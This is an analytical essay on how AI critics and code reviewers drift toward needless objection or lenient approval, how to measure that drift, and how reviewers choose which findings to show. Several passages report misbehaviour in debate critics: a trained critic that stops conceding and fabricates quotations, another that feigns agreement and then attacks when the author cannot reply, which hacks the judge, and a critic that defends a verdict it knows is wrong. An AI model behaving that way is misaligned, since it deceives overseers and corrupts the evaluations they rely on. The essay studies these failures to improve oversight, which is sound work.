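Most answers were right, so the critics had more chances to object needlessly than to miss a flaw. The last two columns therefore understate their leniency. Opus missed half the wrong answers but objected to only two of the 72 right ones.

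Which mistake is more common still depends on the base rate. If the smaller Qwen critic kept the same two rates, its needless objections would outnumber its wrongful endorsements when fewer than 31% of the answers were wrong. For the larger Qwen critic, the threshold would be about 15%.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts to find out how the critics reached their verdicts. In 95–100% of the reviewed cases where critics were right, they had worked through the problem themselves and shown their work. In 85–100% of those where they endorsed a wrong answer, they had accepted the author's rule or way of breaking down the problem and checked the answer against that instead of the original task. On a puzzle, for example, a critic that only checks whether the author applied a rule consistently can be convinced by a wrong rule.

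Critics that objected to right answers had often made a mistake in their own work. One critic traced a program by hand and left out a step that reduced a counter. When the author pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty trace. In a puzzle, another critic worked out the correct rule but misread a 6 in the author's grid as a 7. Needless objections were rarer on puzzles, perhaps because an invented rule has to fit several examples, while a false account of a program can sound plausible to anyone who doesn't run it. However, different models worked on the puzzles and the code, which could also explain the difference.

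These reviews are weaker evidence than the counts. The reviewing model had different instructions for each type of outcome, which could have influenced what it looked for, and no person checked a sample of its labels. The reviews of critics also left out the smaller Qwen model, which objected needlessly most often.

### Why these critics objected so little

These results are evidence against the idea that critics object needlessly whatever their incentives. They can't show whether training would push critics towards needless objections, because the experiment involved no training. Several features of the setup also favoured agreement.

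The instructions for the programming debates told the critic to agree if the solution was reasonable, and warned that it would lose if it objected to a solution that the judge considered correct. In every pairing, most of the answers were right, so an uninformed critic trying to give the right verdict would have endorsed them all. The critic was also the same model as the author and saw the author's solution before deciding whether to agree, so it could easily share the author's mistakes. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

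The rules also prevented the critic from changing its verdict later. In one debate, a program had to construct a tree with certain properties or report that no such tree existed. Its test for impossible requests was too loose, but the critic endorsed the program. While preparing its next speech, the critic noticed the problem, recalled that it had to defend its position, and argued that the program was correct. The judge rejected the program anyway. The paper presents this debate as a success for the critic, even though the critic's speeches supported the wrong side. A critic that is allowed to agree at the start therefore also needs to be able to withdraw its endorsement.

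### What training does to concessions

Rewarding a critic for opposition can make it stop conceding. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to generate solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1−*r*. One version of the critic's instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving the same way as a critic told to argue against every solution.

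The critic rarely concedes because conceding earns it less. It earns nothing if it confirms a right answer and all eight votes accept that answer, while a nitpick that changes two votes earns 0.25. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the critic objected to right answers. But at the generator's best, about three quarters of its answers were right, so a critic that rarely concedes must object to most of the right ones. Against a weaker version of the judge, the critic regularly made up quotations from the solution.

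Even so, the debates improved the generator. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas when it trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Some of the critic's objections identified real gaps, and the judge still worked through the solutions carefully. This depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate.

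A similar experiment had a worse effect on the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the author could no longer reply. The critic used concessions as a tactic because the game did not penalize them. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, although the author's accuracy kept rising.

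Wells and colleagues blame the critic's reward, which gives it no reason to be honest, and its right to the last word. They suggest penalising critiques that the author can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. A debate's rules can in theory make honesty each side's best strategy, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves this for one protocol. Allowing draws may not be enough, since early trials by Kenton and colleagues that allowed them did no better than training without a critic.

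A developer could instead leave the critic untrained, but the evidence on this conflicts. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that scored best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the most effective critiques as well made almost no difference. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, so small effects would have been hard to detect. But Kenton and colleagues found in early trials that debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one.

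Another option is to reward agreement directly. In the discussion of their later write-up, Elasky and colleagues describe a reward they plan to use in training. If the author and critic disagree, the winner gains and the loser loses. If they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if the answer is wrong. Suppose each gain or loss is one point, the judge is always right, and an answer has a probability *p* of being wrong. The critic's average rewards are then

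$$\text{object} = 2p-1 \qquad \text{agree} = -p$$

Objecting has a higher expected reward than agreeing when *p* is above one third. At the base rates of the five pairings, an uninformed critic would therefore always object in three and always agree in the other two. The base-rate-weighted rule for scoring verdicts would remove this incentive.

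## Testing a critic for drift toward objection or approval

Early in training, the debate critic that Kenton and colleagues studied often confirmed correct solutions, but later it rarely did. A change like this is drift if the critic objects more or less readily without having become better at detecting flaws. Overall accuracy can hide drift in either direction, so a developer needs a test that measures each kind of mistake separately. A thorough one has five parts:

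1. Run the critic on outputs with seeded flaws to measure its hit rate.
2. Run it on outputs that experts have verified as sound to measure its false-alarm rate.
3. Run it on matched pairs, which are two versions of an output that differ only in whether the flaw is present.
4. Repeat these runs at fixed points in training and use, with the same outputs and the same prompt.
5. Once the critic is in use, have experts check a random sample of the outputs it endorses, because otherwise nobody records the flaws it misses.

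### Choosing the flawed and sound outputs

Seeding a flaw lets the developer check whether the critic names the right problem. Recchia and colleagues score this separately from the verdict. One of their sets contains explanations that give the right verdict on a program but misdescribe its errors. The best model identified what was wrong with these explanations 40% of the time, and human experts did so 26% of the time. Seeded outputs are a poor source of false-alarm rates, though, because an objection that doesn't match the seeded flaw may point to a real flaw that was already there, as in Song's study.

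Sound outputs are hard to identify because a solution can reach the right final answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and kept a solution only if three experts agreed. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to the hardest set of olympiad problems. If a developer had used final answers to pick "sound" examples from that olympiad set, more than half would have been flawed.

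The sound outputs should also include unusual ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested programs that AI agents wrote to check whether a task had been completed correctly. Each of the 222 tasks came with several valid solutions, some of which used a different approach from the reference solution. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra drew up a list of tools and wrote a program that allowed only those. The list omitted a harmless lookup that the task permitted, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's own tests never included the lookup. Across 19 models, the programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but failed to accept 30–79% of valid ones.

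Yin and colleagues also checked the test set by running three trivial checkers on it. One accepted everything, one rejected everything, and one accepted only the reference solution. A good test set has to show that all three are poor checkers.

### Matched pairs

As in training, matched pairs largely keep a critic from succeeding by detecting differences in topic or style. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a security vulnerability and one with the developers' fix. The models saw one function at a time. The table gives results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

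| | Right on both | Objects to both | Endorses both | Wrong on both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 41% | 45% | 3% | 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, but a critic that objected to every function would also score 0.67. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model objected to both functions in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) and only weakly with how often it was right about both (0.16).

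A critic that flips a coin for each function judges both versions correctly in 25% of pairs, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved, so this measure isn't enough on its own either. The coin-flipping critic also gets both versions wrong in 25% of pairs, and Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This net score equals Youden's index, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, because pairs in which the critic objects to both versions add equally to both rates and cancel out. The net score is 0.16 for Opus and 0.09 for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. For 37 of the 68 models, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

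A critic that objects to both versions of a function may sometimes be right, since the fixed version can still have another vulnerability. Fixes also tend to add code, such as a check on the size of an input, so a critic could learn to look for added checks instead of flaws. The test setup also seems to matter a great deal. In *TREAT* (2025), GPT-4.1 was right on both versions in 90.8% of pairs from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, while Gemini 2.5 Pro objected to both in 72.4%. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, seven mostly newer models got only 7–18% of PrimeVul pairs right. GPT-4.1 wasn't among them, but the large gap is a reason to compare pair results only within one setup.

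### Scores that an uninformed critic cannot win

Zheng and colleagues score critics by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on sound ones. If *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, this is

$$\frac{2h(1-f)}{h+(1-f)}$$

They chose it to balance being overly critical against being unable to find errors. (They also call it F1, although it differs from the F1 in the table above.) A simpler alternative is the product *h*(1−*f*), the chance of being right on both a randomly chosen flawed output and a randomly chosen sound one. Both scores are zero for a critic that gives every output the same verdict. On matched pairs, the product usually overestimates how often a critic gets both right, because critics tend to give two similar texts the same verdict. For Opus, the product is 32%, but it actually got 18% of pairs right.

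Suppose a critic starts with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20% on a test set where 70% of the outputs are flawed. After more training, it judges as before, except that it also objects to a random half of the outputs it would have endorsed.

| | Before | After | Always objects | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
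| Accuracy | 66% | 68% | 70% | 50% |
| F1 (precision and hit rate) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Youden's index | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises because 54% of the outputs the critic used to endorse were flawed, so objecting to them at random is right more often than not. The drift shows in the separate rates, since the hit rate rose by a third but the false-alarm rate tripled. If only 2% of outputs were flawed in use, the same change in rates would cut accuracy from 80% to 41%.

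The harmonic mean and the product both fall, but they are easy to misread because a coin flip scores 0.50 on the first and 0.25 on the second. ProcessBench is stricter, since a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it finds the earliest wrong step. A critic that guessed at random among seven steps could expect a harmonic mean of at most about 0.15.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes, 55 of them wrong. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. At low effort, Haiku, the cheapest model, caught 12 wrong changes and rejected 2 correct ones. At medium effort, it caught 20 and rejected 7 correct ones. (Three of its medium-effort reviews had no usable verdict and counted as rejections.) Accuracy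 rose from 50% to 53%, but Youden's index stayed at 0.16. At high effort, Haiku caught 27 and rejected only 4 correct ones, and the index rose to 0.38 because it was detecting errors better rather than just objecting more often.

Youden's index can also rise through drift alone. Suppose a critic gives each output a suspicion score and objects when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold might raise its hit rate from 29% to 59% and its false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The index would then rise from 0.27 to 0.49, although the scores had not changed. If the critic gives scores or probabilities, the developer can avoid this by setting the threshold at each test so that the critic rejects the same share of sound outputs, say 10%, and then comparing hit rates.

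Verdicts also don't measure how much a reader has to get through. A critic may keep the same two rates while going from two comments per output to five, so the developer should report comments per output and the share that are nitpicks, separately for flawed and sound outputs. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how well a critic detects flaws. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked models to find the errors in short English passages. When the prompt stated the true number of errors, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed near 0.20.

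### Repeating the test

Using the same outputs each time ensures that any change comes from the critic. But the developer should also test it on fresh outputs, because its results depend on the generator's strength and the difficulty of the tasks, as *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) found. A critic that hasn't changed can therefore seem more lenient as the generator improves, or harsher as the tasks get harder. If its rates change on the fresh outputs but not on the fixed ones, the critic probably hasn't drifted. The fixed outputs have to stay out of its training data, or it may learn the answers.

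Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. More frequent tests would show when a problem begins. In one study they cite, a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria during training. Of the criteria it newly counted as met, the share it got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

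After training, it makes sense to repeat the test at regular intervals and whenever the model, prompt or effort setting changes. Some runs should also be exact repeats, to measure how much verdicts vary by chance. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews, no verdict changed, but with so few repeats the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%. Small test sets also make false-alarm rates uncertain. Haiku's rates of 2 in 35 and 7 in 35 have 95% confidence intervals of about 2–19% and 10–36%, so the apparent increase could be partly due to chance.

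### When "sound" outputs turn out to be flawed

A critic that finds flaws the experts missed will appear to raise false alarms. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a method that rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds an error. The most effective version checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, it raised GPT-5-mini's hit rate from about 66% to 82%, but also its false-alarm rate from 8% to 15%.

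Huang and colleagues then examined some of the apparent false alarms by hand.

| | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Of the 50 objections from the three stronger models, 27 identified critical errors and 8 were unfounded. Whether the other 15 count as false alarms depends on how the developer defines a flaw. Nearly all the objections from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, were unfounded, so a developer can't assume that a critic is right when it disagrees with the graders.

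Labelling mistakes can make better detection look like drift. If a share *m* of the "sound" outputs are really flawed, the measured false-alarm rate is

$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)f + m\,h$$

Suppose 5% of the items labeled sound are actually flawed, and the critic's true false-alarm rate is 2%. If its hit rate on flawed items rises from 60% to 90%, its measured false-alarm rate rises from 4.9% to 6.4%, even though it objects to sound items no more often than before.

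Rechecking only the outputs on which the critic and the label disagree, as Huang and colleagues did, biases the results in the critic's favour, because it can turn apparent false alarms into hits but can't uncover flaws that both the critic and the graders missed. Shen and colleagues instead rechecked all 90 of their labels, using written rules fixed before rescoring. They found that eight changes labelled "wrong" were correct and three labelled "correct" were wrong. If rechecking everything is too much work, the developer can recheck every output labelled "sound" that the critic rejected and a random sample of those it accepted, without telling the reviewers which ones the critic rejected. The developer then needs to rescore all earlier tests with the new labels, or the correction will look like drift.

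### How often critics approve flawed work

Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which fits the general leniency of language models as judges. Their counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rarely missed a flaw but often rejected correct responses. The artificial flaws in its test may have been unusually easy to catch, but that wouldn't explain why it rejected so many correct responses.

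In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. After the models used these judgments to revise their answers over five rounds, 66.9–96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the model's approval. Only 1.5–5.9% had become correct.

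Newer and stronger models also let many errors through. In the code-review study, even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong changes while rejecting only 6% of the correct ones. All the wrong changes had passed the original tests, which excluded the most obvious failures. For 32 of the 55, the stricter test that marked them wrong may also have checked for something the task didn't require, so some of these acceptances may have been reasonable.

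Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical and found a similar lean toward approval. The models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. The best model's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where random guessing would average zero. But linguists had selected the sentences for their difficulty, so the models would probably do better on ordinary text. In Yang's study, GPT-5.4 had the opposite tendency. It reported an average of 7.3 more errors per passage than the annotator had marked, though some of the extra errors may have been real.

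### What seems to decide the direction

The prompt can change how readily a model objects without helping it find flaws. Yang told models that a passage had either two more or two fewer errors than it did. For the four GPT and Claude models, this difference of four changed the number of reported errors by 3.3 to 3.7. It hardly affected the two Gemini models, which reported too few errors under every prompt. In one case, GPT-4o found a single real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. A test prompt should therefore never state how many flaws to expect.

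Other instructions do help. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), giving a judge definitions of three kinds of reasoning error raised its detection of omissions by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Telling it to look specifically for omissions added another 11 points, but raised the false-alarm rate on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made it worse at finding the other two kinds of error. Some models are more sensitive to wording than others. Laddha and colleagues found that instructions to be lenient made Llama-3.1-8B accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and strict instructions made Phi-4-mini reject correct ones. But the accuracy of their best judge, Qwen3-14B, varied by less than a tenth of a point.

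Models are more lenient when they judge their own work. Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it repeated essentially the same mistake 79% of the time. The test set should therefore include outputs from several generators, with results on the critic's own outputs reported separately.

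Effort also affects how a critic drifts. In the study by Shen and colleagues, every review that involved no thinking before the answer ended in approval. Approval may be the natural default for a model that reads an output and finds nothing wrong. The checking programs in VerifierBench often defaulted to rejection, because they rejected anything that didn't fit the assumptions built into them. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. These different defaults could explain why the same model might be too lenient when it reads an output but too strict when it writes a test.

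Keeping the prompt fixed does not prevent a critic from drifting during training, because the reward can override the prompt, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' critic.

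## Code review: choosing which findings to show

In code review, a developer proposes a change to a program and colleagues comment on it before it joins the shared code. Almost any change could draw some comment, if only about a name or a missing test, so the base rate of flaws is close to 100% under a broad definition. The developer therefore learns very little from a verdict on the whole change. It is more useful to decide which findings deserve the reader's limited time. Developers already spend 10–15% of their time on code review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026).

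### The value of a finding

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. It reviews every proposed change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. OpenAI accepted that it would miss some real problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. The reviewer should show the findings with the highest value of

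$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *S* is the cost that a right finding saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Showing a finding is worthwhile when this value is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose a correct finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The threshold is then 15/70, or about 21%. If a correct finding saves only 4 minutes, the threshold is above 100% and the reviewer should never show the finding, because checking it takes longer than it saves. The next table uses the same times for checking and false alarms.

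| Time a right finding saves | Show it if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Never |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 10 hours | 2.5% |

This gives a reason to hide nitpicks that a correctness filter would let through, such as OpenAI's example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. A developer could also use the formula as a training reward. With a 4-minute saving, a true nitpick would lose one point, so a critic could no longer earn reward by listing everything that is true.

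The reviewer has to estimate how much time a finding would save if it is right, as well as the probability that it is right. If the reviewer overestimates the saving, it will show findings that aren't worth showing. For example, showing a finding with a 30% chance of being right gains 6 minutes on average if the finding would save an hour, but loses 6 minutes if it would save only 20. The right threshold also differs between a payment system and a notebook, so OpenAI lets users adjust the reviewer with written instructions, from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

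### What the reviewer can see and run

Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. That is fast, but a function that looks unsafe may be harmless if every part of the program that calls it checks the input first. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. Raising the display threshold can't do this, since it reduces false alarms only by hiding some right findings too. (CriticGPT, an influence on this work, had neither kind of access.)

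Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. The reviewer caught a large share of the problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, even with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's, and reducing its computation lowered its performance more on Codex's code. The test covers only known problems, so it doesn't count flaws that nobody had found before.

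In deployment, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Even if every edit meant the finding was correct, 46% would be the average across findings, whereas the display threshold applies to each finding separately. If half the comments had an 85% chance of being correct and the other half had a 7% chance, the average would be 46%, but a reviewer with a 21% threshold should hide the second half.

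The other 64% of Codex's changes drew no comment. OpenAI warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, but the reviewer is tuned to let some real problems pass.

### Checkers for training and checkers for people

OpenAI argues that a checker can be over-sensitive when it is used as a reward in training, but not when people read its findings. In training, catching as many mistakes as possible is the priority. The checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. The formula supports part of this argument, because nobody spends five minutes checking each objection during training. *V* is therefore close to zero, which lowers the threshold in the 60-minute example from 21% to 14%.

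The harm from false alarms depends on what the generator learns from them. Suppose two hypothetical checkers reward accepted outputs with 1 and rejected ones with 0. One has a hit rate (*h*) of 95% and a false-alarm rate (*f*) of 40%, and the other has rates of 60% and 5%. Under either checker, a sound output earns 0.55 points more on average than a flawed one. The usual training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation *s*, so in large groups the average advantage of a sound output over a flawed one is (*h*−*f*)/*s*.

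| | Over-sensitive checker | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that are right, 70% of outputs flawed | 85% | 97% |
| Objections that are right, 5% flawed | 11% | 39% |
| Advantage of sound outputs, 70% flawed | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Advantage of sound outputs, 5% flawed | 1.11 | 2.06 |

The over-sensitive checker gives the generator a slightly clearer signal than the cautious checker when most outputs are flawed. When 5% are flawed, its signal is about half as strong as the cautious checker's, though it still points in the right direction. So if false alarms are random, OpenAI's argument works well for a weak generator or hard tasks and less well once the generator has improved.

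False alarms are more dangerous when they follow a pattern. Suppose the over-sensitive checker rejects 60% of sound programs written plainly but only 20% of those with redundant safety checks, and catches 95% of flawed programs in either style. Fixing a bug in a plain program raises its chance of acceptance from 5% to 40%, while adding redundant checks to a plain program that already works raises it from 40% to 80%. Training would then reward the generator more for padding sound code than for fixing bugs, even though the padding doesn't make the code any better.

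Trębacz and colleagues recognise this risk, warning that a generator could learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs", but they don't measure the effect. They treat training a reviewer for people as a separate task. If the checker consistently misses certain kinds of bug, the generator can also learn to write them. That is usually worse than clumsy code and is a good reason to favour a high hit rate in training, though false alarms can still do harm. A developer can test whether false alarms depend on coding style by running the training checker on verified sound programs in several styles and comparing the false-alarm rates.

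### How much noise the extra comments add

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a code reviewer from Alibaba that filters its own comments. Fixed rules choose which files to review, and a separate agent reviews each one and can search the rest of the repository. A second pass then checks the comments against the changed lines alone. It deletes any comment those lines contradict and keeps the rest, because the reviewing agent may have found evidence in another file. As a result, the filter can miss invented claims about other files.

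The test used 200 real code changes with 1,505 comments that experts had verified. A language model checked whether each new comment matched one of these. The table compares OpenCodeReview with the review command in Claude Code, both run with the same two Claude models.

| | Comments | Matches | Precision | Share of known issues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
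| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Opus 4.8, OpenCodeReview | 465 | 176 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 1,200 | 191 | 15.9% | 12.7% |

With Opus 4.6, Claude Code wrote about 30 comments per change and OpenCodeReview wrote fewer than five. Claude Code's 5,091 additional comments produced 134 more matches, so 2.6% of the additional comments were right by this measure. If checking each comment takes 5 minutes and each false alarm takes another 10, the additional comments would be worth showing only if each right finding saved more than nine hours on average.

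That conclusion depends on the answer key, because a useful comment that the experts didn't list counts as a false alarm. If a fifth of the additional unmatched comments were correct and as valuable as the others, 22% of the additional comments would be correct, just enough to justify showing them if each correct one saves an hour. More than 80 senior engineers helped check the answer key, which makes that many omissions less likely, but it could easily be missing valid nitpicks.

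Li and colleagues credit the filter for much of the precision, but they did not test the system without it, and the two systems also differ in their tools and in how they divide up the work. The choice of model matters too. Claude Code wrote five times as many comments with Opus 4.6 as with Opus 4.8.

### What developers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study led mostly by Microsoft researchers, draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. The table shows how many survey respondents had each problem with AI review at least half the time.

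| Problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Comments missed important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These figures describe how often people notice a problem, so 35% is not the share of comments that were wrong. Still, missed issues and nitpicks were both common complaints, and changing the threshold cannot reduce both. Doing so requires a reviewer that ranks findings better, which is presumably why repository access helped OpenAI's reviewer.

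Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet 56% said that keeping up with the volume of changes had become harder since AI began helping to write code, and only 22% said it had become easier. People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than others did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 25.9% of respondents called low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers a major problem.

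Many developers choose by hand which findings to show. Of those asked how they use AI for review, 46% said they generate comments and post only some, while 23% let the AI post automatically. One interviewee stopped automatic posting after colleagues complained about the volume, and now runs the AI reviewer privately and sifts its comments. This spares the code's author some false alarms, but someone still has to check every finding. The most popular remedy in the study was to have authors or AI tools review a change before a colleague does. That moves the checking to the author, who knows what the code was meant to do.

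### The Glasswing backlog

Checking can become a bottleneck even when most findings are right. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to find security vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard showed these totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
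| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Human review was already the bottleneck in early October, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Within a month, the models had added almost 9,000 more candidates, while reviewers had checked a few hundred more.

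Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of fixes by the security company VulnCheck. In Anthropic's detailed ledger, only 217 findings were marked "fixed", while 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked that way. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 are part of the 629 patched findings on the dashboard, so 217 understates the repairs. Even 629 is 12% of the reported findings, though patches take time and many of these reports were recent.

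The 94.2% also counts findings that may not be useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In the formula, a second report of a known bug has a high *p* but saves nothing, so checking it wastes the reader's time. Severity estimates can also be too high. KIberblick quotes an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

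To work around the bottleneck, Anthropic now sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. According to the dashboard, 3,225 findings have gone directly to maintainers and may include false positives. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November. They confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. Many people have searched curl for flaws, so the base rate there may be unusually low. Some of the 19 may be ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the curl result is a good reason not to apply the 94.2% to unreviewed reports.

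A display threshold does not solve this kind of overload. Suppose missing a real vulnerability leads to 100 hours of extra work, checking a report takes three hours, and a false alarm wastes one more. Any report with more than a 4% chance of being real is worth showing. If the 45 reports that curl's lead developer received each had a 24% chance, the rate among curl's assessed reports, all of them would be well above the threshold, and checking them would take 135 hours. A maintainer with 30 hours to spare needs to rank the reports by expected value per hour of checking, and the threshold only marks where the list should end.

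Reports that are quicker to check also help. KIberblick runs its own small vulnerability search, sends a reproducible demonstration with each report, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Its projects and scale differ from Anthropic's, so this is only weak evidence that prior checking explains the higher rate.

### Does an edit show that the finding was right?

OpenAI reports that code authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments overall, which it takes as a sign that the reviewer finds real problems. An edit is easy to record and shows that the author did more than click a button. But authors sometimes change the code after a wrong comment or leave it unchanged after a correct one.

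One developer in the study by Newman and colleagues said that some AI comments looked plausible but made no sense, and that people introduced problems by changing the code in response. This may happen more often when the code's author passes comments to a coding agent, which can make an edit in seconds. But 45% of respondents said that authors ignored AI comments at least half the time. An author may also postpone fixing a real bug or decide it isn't worth fixing, as the Glasswing figures illustrate.

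These responses distort the edit rate, just as labelers' mistakes distort a measured base rate, so the same edit rate can result from very different levels of precision. If authors act on 80% of right comments and 20% of wrong ones, an edit rate of 46% means that 43% of comments are right. If they act on 60% of right comments and 5% of wrong ones, the same edit rate means that 75% are right.

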